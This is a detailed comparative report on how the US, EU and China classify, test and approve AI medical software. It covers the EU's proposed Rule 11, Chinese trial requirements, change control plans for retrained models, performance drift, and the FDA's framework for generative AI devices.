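The May compromise did not end the argument, because the Commission had already proposed a revision of the MDR itself on 16 December 2025. The proposal, COM(2025) 1023, includes a new Rule 11. The Commission's summary lists software among the products that would move to lower classes. The proposal's preamble also describes moves to lower classes, but its only examples are surgical instruments and accessories to implants. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects that software with a limited impact may move down. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference mainly expected the change to clarify classification.

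The proposed text reverses the starting point. Software with a medical use would be in Class I unless one of three exceptions applies, whereas the present rule starts at IIa. The exceptions depend on whether the patient's situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and on whether the software "drives" or "informs" clinical management. The most natural reading gives this result:

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
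|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

The first column is partly an interpretation, because the proposal doesn't use the words "diagnoses or treats" there. It puts software for a critical situation "with a risk of causing death" in Class III, and software that drives care in a critical situation in Class IIb. The two clauses are consistent if the first covers software with a more decisive role.

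The readings differ in the bottom row. Under the third exception, software for a disease "in a non-serious situation" is in Class IIa. Taken literally, this covers all such software, whatever its role. Every disease is critical, serious or non-serious, so hardly any medical software would be left in Class I, and the new starting point would have almost no effect. The Commission probably did not intend this, but a notified body could defend this reading from the text.

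The proposal would lower classes considerably compared with a literal reading of the present rule. A program that informs the care of a critically ill patient could be in Class III today and would be in Class IIa under the proposal. Compared with the MDCG's table, which assessors can already use, the proposal changes at most two of the nine boxes, both in the bottom row, from Class IIa to Class I. The Commission would mostly be turning existing guidance into law.

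A nodule detector would stay in Class IIa or above, since suspected lung cancer is at least a serious condition. The change would matter more for something like an app that looks at photos of mild acne and suggests a treatment to the doctor. If the app moved to Class I, no notified body would review it, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply either, because they depend on the need for an outside assessment.

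COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, also objects to the wording. In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, it says that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation, and it asks for the deletion of a condition that the software's output "confers a clinical benefit". Deleting the condition seems sensible, because a maker could otherwise escape the rule by arguing that its product confers no such benefit.

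### Less checking by notified bodies, and a second attempt to move devices

Under the revision, certificates would normally no longer expire, and periodic reviews would replace renewal. For Class IIa and most Class IIb devices, the notified body would read the file of one representative product and look at others later only if it had a specific concern. For a company with ten Class IIa products, nine files might never be read by anyone outside the company. If earlier audits and safety data raised no concerns, inspections would take place every two years. Notified bodies and makers could also agree in advance on plans for future software changes.

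In return, the notified bodies would be supervised more closely. Teams with experts from the Commission and other member states would help monitor them at least every two years, and the group that coordinates them would report to the MDCG. This could reduce the differences between assessors, but it wouldn't make up for the files they would no longer read.

The revision would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the same change that the negotiators rejected in May. The wording supports Health Action International's worry. When the EU moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, the proposal provides only that the Commission "may" set AI requirements where needed, taking the AI Act's list into account. If the Commission did nothing, the explicit duties on training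 data, logging and human oversight would no longer apply to devices. Changing "may" to "must" and adding a deadline would address most of this objection while still giving companies their single route.

Some member states seem to have noticed the gap. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, and some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. Several were also cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

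On 8 December 2026 the health ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued the same day, welcomed progress but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. The association has a financial interest in keeping these checks, because some of the German TÜV testing companies it represents are notified bodies and are paid to carry them out. It proposes reducing the checks only for makers with a proven record of quality. The FDA rejected a similar idea when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. *MDR-Reform*, from the drug industry association Pharma Deutschland, instead criticises the Council for keeping a duty to renew certificates, which the Commission had wanted to abolish.

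Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. As of June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, after which it must agree a final text with the Council. Companies meanwhile have to prepare for AI Act duties that may never apply to them directly. If Parliament and the Council agree to move devices to Section B and the change takes effect before 2 August 2028, most of those duties will be removed before they start to apply.

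## How does China evaluate AI medical software?

In China, as in the US, a company applies to the government for approval, but the national agency, the NMPA, shares the work with provincial regulators. The NMPA approves domestic Class III devices and imported Class II and III devices, and its Center for Medical Device Evaluation reviews the files. Provincial regulators approve domestic Class II devices and inspect Chinese makers' quality systems for both classes. For a Beijing company's Class III nodule detector, the national centre reviews the file and Beijing's regulator inspects the company's quality system. *医疗器械注册与备案管理办法* (2021), the regulation on device registration, sets out this division.

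Besides the usual risk analysis, clinical evidence, labels and quality documents, the file contains "product technical requirements", a list of measurable performance and safety figures, each with a method for checking it. The device must pass tests against this list before the company can start a trial or apply. The NMPA attaches the approved list to the certificate, which lasts five years, and the product must keep meeting these requirements.

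The centre has 90 working days to review a Class III file, and 60 more if it asks for more material. The count pauses while the maker gathers that material, which can take up to a year, and while officials inspect the company or consult outside experts. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2024), in *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China*, estimate that registration takes about 18 months without a clinical trial and 36 months or more with one.

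### Decision support and algorithm maturity

In July 2021 the NMPA issued principles for classifying AI medical software. *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* (Mok, 2021) reports that they define it as software that works on "medical device data" and uses AI for a medical purpose. These data come from devices and include CT images, heart traces and microscope pictures.

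The class then depends on what the software does and on how mature its algorithm is. An algorithm has low maturity if it is not yet on the market, or if nobody has properly established its safety and effectiveness. For these algorithms, Xu and Li (2021), in *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs*, summarise the result as follows:

- Software that supports clinical decisions is in Class III. It might pick out lesions, judge whether they are malignant, advise on drugs or draft a treatment plan.
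- Software that does not support decisions is in Class II. It might process images or take measurements that a doctor uses for reference.

A nodule detector is therefore in Class III, while a program that only measures a nodule the radiologist has already marked would be in Class II.

If the algorithm is mature, the maker looks the product up in the NMPA's ordinary device catalogue, which may put it in the same class as a product whose algorithm is not mature. The evaluation centre's 2023 guideline on detection software puts the whole category in Class III, with no exception for well-established algorithms. The definition of maturity is also loose, with no minimum number of years, patients or products. Makers can discuss the question with the NMPA before they apply.

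The test does not take into account how ill the patient is. Under the Chinese principles, new software that suggests treatments for mild acne would be in Class III, the same class as new software that suggests treatments for lung cancer. The IMDRF's framework and the EU's proposed Rule 11 both rank software by its role and the seriousness of the patient's condition. The industry association APACMed based its proposals in *基于 IMDRF 视角下的中国医疗器械软件分类的政策建议* (2022) on the IMDRF framework.

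Because China limits its rules to device data, it also classifies some software differently from the US. Suppose a neural network recommends a treatment based on a patient's records and written test reports, without explaining why. The US would probably classify it as a device, because the doctor can't review the basis for the advice. China probably would not, because the software processes no device data, although a bad recommendation would harm the patient just as much.

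### What the 2022 guideline asks for

The evaluation centre published its main guideline on AI devices, *人工智能医疗器械注册审查指导原则*, in March 2022, building on the 2019 review points for deep-learning software. The guideline is not binding, but it describes what reviewers expect in the "algorithm research report", which covers the software from its requirements through data collection, training and testing.

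The maker explains where the scans came from, how staff cleaned and labeled them, and how it divided them into training, tuning and test sets. The training set should be balanced, because a network trained on very few examples of a rare type of nodule will learn little about it. The tuning and test sets should have the mix of cases that doctors meet in practice, since otherwise the measured accuracy would not carry over to hospitals. *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分》*, an article explaining a 2022 industry standard, describes requirements for documenting a dataset and a method for judging its quality. A companion standard from the same year covers labeling. Both are recommended standards, so makers may use other methods.

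The maker justifies its choice of algorithm and shows that it trained the network on enough data, for instance by plotting a curve of performance against the number of training scans. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, more scans would probably have improved the software. For black-box algorithms, the maker should analyse which factors affect performance, and the guideline recommends relating the results to existing medical knowledge.

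The maker also runs a stress test on rare or unusual real scans and an adversarial test on altered scans, such as ones with added noise. An ordinary test set may contain no example of an unusual anatomy. These tests partly solve that problem, but they cover only the unusual cases the maker thought to include.

The clinical evidence required depends on how new the product is. According to Han and colleagues, the guideline lets makers evaluate simpler functions, which give no advice on decisions, by comparing them with similar products on the market. Makers can do the same for decision support, preferably using a product that went through a proper clinical trial. New functions, algorithms and uses need their own trial.

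### A Chinese trial, step by step

The 2023 guideline on detection software, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则*, includes a worked example for lung nodules. It is a reader study with twelve doctors. Half of them start with the software and half without it, and a break of typically four to six weeks separates the two rounds. The number of scans comes from three calculations, each with the usual 80% chance of success:

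| What the trial measures | Expected change with the software | Result needed | Minimum number of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (area under the curve) | +0.05 | Better than without it | 87, half of them with nodules |
| Share of nodules found | +6.9 points | Better than without it | 58 with nodules, at two nodules each |
| Share of nodule-free patients correctly cleared | −5.5 points | Less than 10 points worse | 157 without nodules |

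The largest requirements for each group of scans add up to 215. The guideline raises this to 228 to allow for 5% of scans dropping out and another 5% being unusable, but the increase covers only one of these losses. Covering both would take about 240 scans.

These numbers are much smaller than the 470 scans with nodules needed to show that software has a sensitivity above 80%. The trial instead tests whether doctors do better with the software than without it. Each doctor is compared with themselves, and twelve doctors reading 215 scans twice produce 5,160 readings.

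The example assumes that the software will lower doctors' specificity, the share of people without nodules whom they correctly clear, by 5.5 percentage points. That would mean 55 more false alarms for every 1,000 people without nodules, and the guideline's 10-point limit would allow 100. The trial does not measure how many of the extra nodules found are cancer, so it cannot show whether the benefit justifies the false alarms. The guideline bases its limit on results for ClearRead CT, the American detector that Fujifilm used as its predicate.

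Archived scans are less suitable for software that works during a live procedure, because the doctor's handling of the camera changes what the software can detect. The guideline's second example is software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Each participant has two examinations in a row, one with the software and one without, in random order. An adenoma, the type of polyp that can become cancer, counts as missed if only the second examination finds it. If the maker expects the first examination to miss 10% of adenomas with the software and 30% without it, each group needs this many adenomas:

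n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.10)² ≈ 59

At 0.6 adenomas per person, that takes about 98 people per group. Allowing for 10% dropout brings it to 110, or 220 in total.

### How many devices China has approved

*Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) gives the fullest count, with 154 approvals up to 30 June 2025. Zhang and Yan searched a database of Chinese registrations for terms such as "deep learning" and "algorithm" in product descriptions and intended uses, removed false hits and routine renewals, and checked the result against an earlier list. Yearly approvals rose from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, and there were 20 in the first half of 2025. Nodule detection software was the most common product, with 14 approvals. All the devices were for use by health professionals, not patients.

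Of the 154 devices, 123 (79.9%) were in Class III and 31 in Class II. The two classes reached the market on very different evidence:

| Main clinical evidence | Class III | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 116 (94.3%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 (4.1%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Exempt from clinical evaluation | 2 (1.6%) | 21 (67.7%) |

The 94.3% figure shows that some kind of trial is close to routine for Class III devices. But a Chinese "clinical trial" can be a reader study on archived scans, so the figure is not evidence that makers followed patients to see whether they lived longer.

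Some AI medical software in China is in Class II, contrary to the common claim that the NMPA puts all of it in Class III, which appears, for example, in *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* (Wang, 2025). That claim matches the approvals of 2020 and 2021, when every device was in Class III. After the 2021 principles took effect, the Class II share rose from 3 of 26 approvals (11.5%) in 2022 to 7 of 20 (35%) in the first half of 2025. The claim persisted partly because an influential earlier count focused on national approvals, which don't include domestic Class II devices because provinces approve them.

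The direction of the trend is fairly clear, but the last figure, 35%, is uncertain because it comes from only 20 approvals. Its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 57%. Based on the totals, 21 of the 83 approvals in 2023 and 2024 were in Class II. That share, about a quarter, is a better guide to current practice.

More Class II approvals also mean that more software gets a lighter check. Most of the exempt products process images. Zhang and Yan recommend clearer criteria for exemption and stricter evidence of similarity. Provincial reviews focus on the application documents. For example, Beijing's draft rules for Class II software, *第二类医疗器械独立软件技术审评规范*, have reviewers check that the performance figures are clear and that the intended purpose is consistent throughout.

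Zhang and Yan found no safety-related recalls among the 154 devices, whereas American companies had recalled 5.8% of the AI devices in the study of the 2023 FDA list. They suggest that the difference reflects China's later start and less open data. The lack of recalls is weak evidence that Chinese devices are safer, because fewer problems are visible when a regulator publishes less about them.

### Innovation, priority and emergency review

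The NMPA handles some devices through special channels. Of the 123 Class III AI devices, 19 went through innovation review, two through priority review and two through emergency review. No Class II device went through a special channel.

For innovation review, a company must hold a Chinese patent on the core technology, or the rights to one, and apply within five years of the patent's publication. A published patent application can be enough if an official search report finds the technology new and inventive. The product's design must be nearly final, and the product must work in a way that is new to China, improve fundamentally on similar products, be technically among the world's leaders and have clear clinical value. If the product qualifies, the NMPA assigns specific staff to the company, and the evaluation centre can discuss trial plans and interim results with the company before it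 applies for approval. These provisions speed up the process without lowering the standard of evidence.

Devices that meet a clinical need, such as those for rare diseases, cancer or children, can qualify for priority review under conditions that vary by group. Devices in a major national science or research programme can also qualify, and the regulation does not require a separate finding of clinical need for them. In a public health emergency, the NMPA can run product tests, inspections and file review at the same time. Separately, it can approve devices for life-threatening diseases that have no effective treatment, on condition that the maker completes further studies after the device goes on sale.

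The innovation channel is selective. In 2025 the NMPA received 457 applications to enter it, for devices of all kinds, and admitted 104 (23%), according to GMT8 Press's *A total of 457 applications for special approval of innovative medical devices* (2026). It approved 76 innovative devices that year, 17% more than in 2024, and priority approvals rose from 8 to 25, according to CAIVD's *China Sees Strong Momentum in Medical Device Innovation and High-End Development* (2026).

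On 3 July 2025 the NMPA announced ten measures to support "high-end" devices. They cover medical robots, advanced imaging, AI devices and new biomaterials. *China's Strategy for Advancing High-End Medical Devices in 2025* (Interesse, 2025) describes the measures as a major push for innovation and global competitiveness. The NMPA will continue the special review for high-end devices that are new to China and internationally leading, and promises stronger supervision after sale.

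The NMPA has since approved several ambitious treatment devices. In March 2026 it approved an implanted brain-computer interface from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people compensate for lost hand movement. CGTN's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. In July the NMPA approved a Chinese robot for complex spinal surgery, according to *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026), from the Beijing office of the Italian trade agency (ITA). Neither report describes its product as AI, so the approvals are better evidence of the NMPA's willingness to clear high-risk devices than of how it judges algorithms.

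So far, AI software has moved closer to treatment mainly by helping to plan it. Infervision's surgical planning software, which went through innovation review, finds nodules of 4 mm or larger and shows the surgeon where they are relative to important structures in the chest. An error in this software could affect an operation directly, unlike an error in detection software.

### Caution or industrial policy?

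Han and colleagues say China puts this software in high risk classes out of caution, because the technology is new and nobody has fully assessed its clinical risks. The pattern since 2021 fits this explanation. The NMPA relaxed the class for software that measures or processes images but kept it for software that influences decisions. The strict class would also be an odd way to protect Chinese companies, because they make nearly all the devices in it and have to pay for the trials.

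But the NMPA also has an economic mission. The registration regulation lists the high-quality development of the device industry among the purposes of its special reviews. A government call for AI device projects, *2025 年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), specifies proprietary core technology and a working principle that is new to China, or a fundamental improvement on existing products. These criteria closely follow the conditions for innovation review, so a company that meets the government's industrial goals already meets many of the conditions for the faster channel. ITA's bulletin likewise describes the spinal robot as reducing China's reliance on imports.

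Very few approvals have gone to foreign makers. In Zhang and Yan's study, Siemens is the only foreign company with more than one approved device, and it has three. The study assigns all 154 devices to makers in Chinese cities, so it may have missed imports. Han, Ceross and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Analysis of AI in Medical Device Software in China*, searched the national device database differently and found 43 AI devices, more than 90% of them domestic. They list four foreign makers, Siemens, Varian, Nucletron and MIM Software.

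The small foreign share of medical AI in China is weaker evidence of protectionism than it appears, because foreign companies also have a small share of other medical software in the same database. Imported machines with non-AI software make up about 11% of all the medical software that Han and colleagues found. Their search also misses AI built into scanners, because the entries often don't mention it, and large foreign manufacturers sell many scanners. The true foreign share of medical AI in China is therefore probably higher than either study suggests.

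Foreign makers must also have a legal agent in China, submit everything in Chinese, and prove that their home country or the country of manufacture allows the product on the market. Only innovative devices not yet sold there are exempt from this proof. A company that makes its software in the US therefore normally needs FDA clearance to enter China, and the NMPA still does its own review of the device. Chinese limits on exporting patient data make a local trial more expensive.

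The classification test looks more like caution than industrial policy, while the special channels serve industrial policy fairly openly. It is harder to tell whether the NMPA also treats foreign applicants more harshly. The studies count approvals, and a low number could mean that the NMPA refuses foreign products or that few foreign companies apply. Refusal rates for foreign and Chinese applicants with similar products would help, but neither study has them.

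## What happens when the software changes after approval?

A regulator approves the version of the software that it examined, but the maker usually starts improving it straight away, as radiologists complain about certain false marks, new training scans come in, and hospitals buy new scanners. Requiring a full new approval for every retrained model would leave patients with an older and possibly worse one for months, while requiring none would mean that the approved version was soon no longer the one in use.

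Suppose a company validates a nodule detector mostly on one manufacturer's CT scanners, as Coreline Soft did. The detector misses more nodules on a second manufacturer's scanners, whose images have a slightly different grain. The company adds 5,000 scans from those machines to its training set and retrains the network. This keeps the network's design but changes nearly all the numbers inside it, so the new version could miss nodules on the first manufacturer's scanners that the previous version found. A reviewer would want to know whether the software works on the second manufacturer's scanners and whether it has got worse on the first's.

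### United States: approving the plan in advance

Without a prior arrangement, the American maker would probably have to file a new 510(k), because the retraining could significantly affect how well the software works. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this. The maker submits the plan with an application for the device, the FDA reviews both together, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without asking again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept these plans in December 2022, although the agency had accepted some before then, according to Al-Faruque (2026), *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

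The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), non-binding guidance for AI devices that the agency first finalized in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each change it intends to make. New makes and models of imaging equipment are among the changes that the FDA considers suitable, so the nodule company could list CT scanners from other manufacturers that meet a minimum image quality.
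- **Modification protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect the data, retrain the network, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed beforehand. Test scans should generally come from hospitals that supplied no training scans.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests control the risks. The main risk here is a loss of accuracy on the old scanners.

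The pass marks largely determine how much protection the plan gives. Suppose the protocol lets the new version's sensitivity on the old scanners fall at most five percentage points below the original's. Suppose also that the two versions are equally sensitive overall but disagree on 12% of nodules, each finding some that the other misses. With the usual error rates, and one nodule per scan, the maker needs this many scans with nodules:

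n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / 0.05² ≈ 376

If the limit on the loss is two points, the maker needs about 2,350 scans. The new scanners need a separate test. If the maker collects too few scans, it can't show that the loss is within the limit, so it can't release the update.

The FDA guidance uses hypothetical examples to show which changes a plan covers. In one, a company has permission to extend its skin lesion software to more smartphones with suitable cameras. It can add two phones that pass the tests, but it needs a new submission for a heat-sensing camera, which the plan doesn't cover. In another, a company needs a new submission because it retrained its ventilator software as planned but checked the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The nodule company could also need a new submission if it replaced its panel of expert radiologists with a different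 method of deciding which spots are nodules.

A maker that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or a court injunction. It can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use, and it generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. The FDA also recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes.

Two further safeguards address the drift that can build up along a chain of predicates. First, in its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will compare an update with earlier versions, including the original, so that small losses in performance can't add up unnoticed over several updates. Second, a competitor that uses the detector as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not one the maker later changed under the plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

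The weak point is that the FDA normally doesn't see the test results before the update reaches hospitals. It has approved the method, which the company then applies to its own product. If the company later files another submission, it should summarise the changes it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. A company that tests carelessly, or quietly drops difficult scans from the test set, might not be found out until an inspection or a complaint. That risk seems acceptable for a nodule detector with clear pass marks, but it would be harder to accept for changes whose effects are difficult to measure.

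### European Union: two versions of the same idea

European makers don't yet have an equivalent they can count on. Under the MDR, the rules for changes depend partly on the risk class. For a Class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For Class IIa and most Class IIb devices, the maker must report planned "substantial" changes to its quality system or to the range of devices it covers, which leaves more room for argument about a retrained model. MDCG 2020-3, the guidance on older devices, normally treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, but not bug fixes or security updates. The nodule company would be wise to ask its notified body first. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* that the EU offers only limited advance authorisation, so outdated models are more likely to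 stay in use.

The AI Act contains a version of advance approval. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the maker specified in advance and described in the documentation for the first assessment do not count. This exception refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, whereas the nodule detector's maker retrains it in-house and sends out a new version. The detector's planned updates are probably exempt anyway, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification includes only changes that were not foreseen in the first assessment.

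For medical devices, this rule is due to apply from August 2028. The European Commission's proposal to revise the MDR contains a second version. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes a maker can make without telling them, changes it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Where appropriate, the notified body and the maker would agree on a predetermined change control plan. According to RAPS, the Commission means this to cover software, including AI. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports a clearer line between changes that do and don't need approval.

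The two versions may never apply at the same time. If medical devices move to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the same proposal intends, Article 43(4) will no longer apply to them directly, leaving only the plan under the MDR. Each notified body would agree plans with its own clients, so one might let the nodule company add any scanner above a certain image quality while another insisted on a list of specific scanner models. The FDA can be inconsistent too, but a single agency can more easily notice its own inconsistencies.

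### China: sorting updates by their effect

China's 2022 guideline on AI devices divides software updates into major and minor ones (Tang, Li and Wang, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-enabled healthcare access and user experience*). A major update needs a "change registration", an application to amend the existing approval. The maker handles a minor update through its own quality system and includes it in its next application.

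An update is normally major if the maker alters the network's design, the processing steps or the type of input, or discards the old training data and retrains on entirely new data. If the maker only adds training data, as the nodule company did, it tests the new version on the same test set and with the same measures as at the last registration. A statistically significant difference makes the update major, and otherwise it is minor.

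This is simple and fairly objective, but it has two flaws. The old test set contains no scans from the new scanners, so the comparison can't show whether the retraining worked. Significance also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose the old version found 85% of nodules and the new one finds 80%, because it finds 4% that the old version missed but misses 9% that the old version found. On a test set of 100 nodules, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of about 0.27, which is far from significant, so the update would be minor. On 400 nodules, the same change gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the update would be major.

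So too little data stops an update under an American plan but can let one proceed without review under China's comparison. In China, a clear improvement also triggers a review, just as a clear decline does. The problem of too little data is limited, because reviewers have already seen the test set and could have rejected it as too small. The nodule company would probably need a change registration anyway, since its approved documents list the compatible scanners and it wants to add some.

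China may now have an easier procedure. Wang reports that it simplified change registration in 2023 for AI devices whose core algorithm stays the same, but the date is doubtful because the source cited is the 2025 measures for high-end devices. It is also unclear what "core algorithm" covers. If it means the design of the network, the retrained detector qualifies, but if it includes the numbers that training produces, hardly any retrained model does. Even under the first interpretation, the company would get a simpler application, not permission in advance.

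China is strictest about software that keeps learning from its users' data. Under the 2022 guideline, makers must switch this function off or keep it out of clinical use. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but it suggests that makers set firm limits on how far the software can change and discuss the plans with the agency early.

### When the software stays the same but gets worse

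An AI device can also lose accuracy without any update when the patients, the scanners or the way doctors work change. This is called performance drift. One form is calibration drift, where a model's risk estimates stop matching what happens to patients. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of kidney failure and only 12% develop it, doctors will treat too many of them. Lee and colleagues note that calibration drift can occur without any retraining in models that predict acute kidney injury.

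All three systems rely heavily on incident reports. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions. China allows 7 days for a death and 20 for a serious injury. The EU normally allows 15 days, and less for deaths and public health threats. The Commission wants to extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for less severe incidents.

Incident reports are a poor way to find drift in a nodule detector. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule that the software also missed won't know there is anything to report. If the cancer comes to light two years later, few people would trace the late diagnosis to the software. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and whether they have a plan for monitoring real-world performance and, if not, why they don't need one. A maker can answer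 these questions in its change control plan, but the US has no general requirement that makers keep measuring a device's accuracy after sale.

European law formally requires more. Article 83 of the MDR requires makers to run a system that collects and analyses data on each device throughout its lifetime, and Article 72 of the AI Act will add a similar duty for AI systems if it still applies to medical devices in 2028. But the Commission's proposal would also make regular safety reports less frequent, and makers of Class IIa devices would update them only when necessary. China's 2022 guideline covers research after sale on whether the software works in settings beyond those of the original tests, and the newer conditional approvals require continued monitoring.

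Nobody has published a good overall figure for how often these arrangements catch a problem. The best-known failure involved a model the FDA had not cleared, so it fell outside them. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a warning model from the American records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Its accuracy was 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using it, which shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed when nobody has to measure it. Recalls are also weak evidence of how well monitoring works, because most American recalls concerned software defects, which are much easier to notice than a gradual loss of accuracy.

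Even a hospital that checks for a drop in performance can take months to confirm one. Suppose the detector's sensitivity falls from 85% to 80% after a hospital replaces its scanners. With the usual error rates, the hospital needs about 430 scans with nodules to establish the drop, and experts have to reread them all to find what the software missed. A hospital with 100 such scans a month would need more than four months. The maker could pool data from 20 hospitals, but if only one has the problem, overall sensitivity falls by a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting that takes around 160,000 scans. Monitoring therefore has to break results down by hospital and scanner, which makes the samples small again.

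In its September 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked which measures to use, where the data should come from, what should trigger a response, and how doctors' use of the software affects its performance. The agency proposed no rules.

### How close are the three?

In principle, none of the three systems requires a maker to get a full new approval for every change. But only the US has a process in full operation for approving changes in advance, within set limits.

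| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval of changes | Yes, in law since 2022 | AI Act rule due in 2028, MDR plans proposed | Not in the 2022 guideline |
| Who would approve the plan | FDA | The maker's notified body | – |
| What lets a retrained detector skip a new review | Passing the tests in its plan | Now, a judgement that the change isn't substantial. Later, perhaps a plan | No significant difference on the old test set, and no change to the approved documents |

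Predetermined change control plans have international support. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes a plan with the same three parts as the American one, and the forum's members include China, the EU and the US. The document is non-binding and warns that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans. It applies to all device software, and *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances* (McCarty, 2025) described this scope, when the document was still a draft, as an awkward fit with the FDA's separate guidance for AI.

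The EU seems likely to end up with something close to the American model, although a notified body will approve the plan, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. China is harder to classify. It permits some change by treating updates more lightly when the core algorithm stays the same, but the NMPA sets one boundary for everyone, and makers find out which side an update falls on after they have built it. An American maker proposes its own boundary and gets an answer before building the update.

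The IMDRF text also identifies a more basic obstacle to using one plan in all markets. A plan only makes sense for changes that would otherwise need approval, and each jurisdiction decides for itself which changes those are. The nodule company might need a plan in the US for an update that counts as minor in China. Or it might be able to release a retrained model in Boston immediately, in Munich after a discussion with its notified body, and in Shanghai after a change registration. For some months, hospitals in the three cities would then be using different versions under one product name. A Chinese reviewer who wanted to rely on the FDA's assessment would also have to find out which version it covered and whether that version was still in use.

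## How should generative AI devices be judged?

A retrained nodule detector may find more nodules or fewer, but it still takes in a CT scan and returns boxes, so a reviewer can test it the same way as the old version. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, produces new text or images and is much harder to test. A generative program could read a chest scan, draft the radiologist's report and answer questions about it. Companies are developing something close to this. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA has given its "breakthrough" designation, meant to speed up promising devices, to features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, made by Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners.

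### Why the usual tests fit badly

Testers can't collect a representative sample of every question a doctor might type into the report program, in every wording, the way a detector's maker can collect scans that resemble those in hospitals. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing to be practical.

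The program may also answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to one question one time in ten. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and would need to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. The answers are also harder to mark, because two drafts can be worded differently and both be right, so a tester can't just measure how far the software's box overlaps the experts' box.

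A single draft report can also involve several tasks, such as measuring a nodule, commenting on the size of the heart and suggesting a date for the next scan. Sensitivity for nodules covers only the first of these. Users can also ask the program for things outside its intended purpose, such as which chemotherapy to give.

Makers of generative AI devices often don't control the core of their product, because they build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. They may not know what data that company used. China's nodule guideline requires makers to prove that no test scan was also a training scan, which they couldn't do without knowing the training data. The other company can also update the model, which changes the device without any action by its maker.

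### How independently it acts, and how much harm it could do

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions about these problems. It is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, in four steps: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports examples that show how both axes matter:

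| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. A firm instruction would still be an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor", and a chat that starts with general information can become more directive as it goes on. Patients may be at greater risk than doctors because they are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending everyone with chest pain to hospital would count as a failure, as would sending too few.

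The report program would rank low on the first axis because a radiologist signs the draft, but high on the second because a draft that leaves out a cancer can delay treatment. This classification resembles the IMDRF's framework and the EU's proposed Rule 11, but the FDA's version extends the first axis to software that acts without human supervision.

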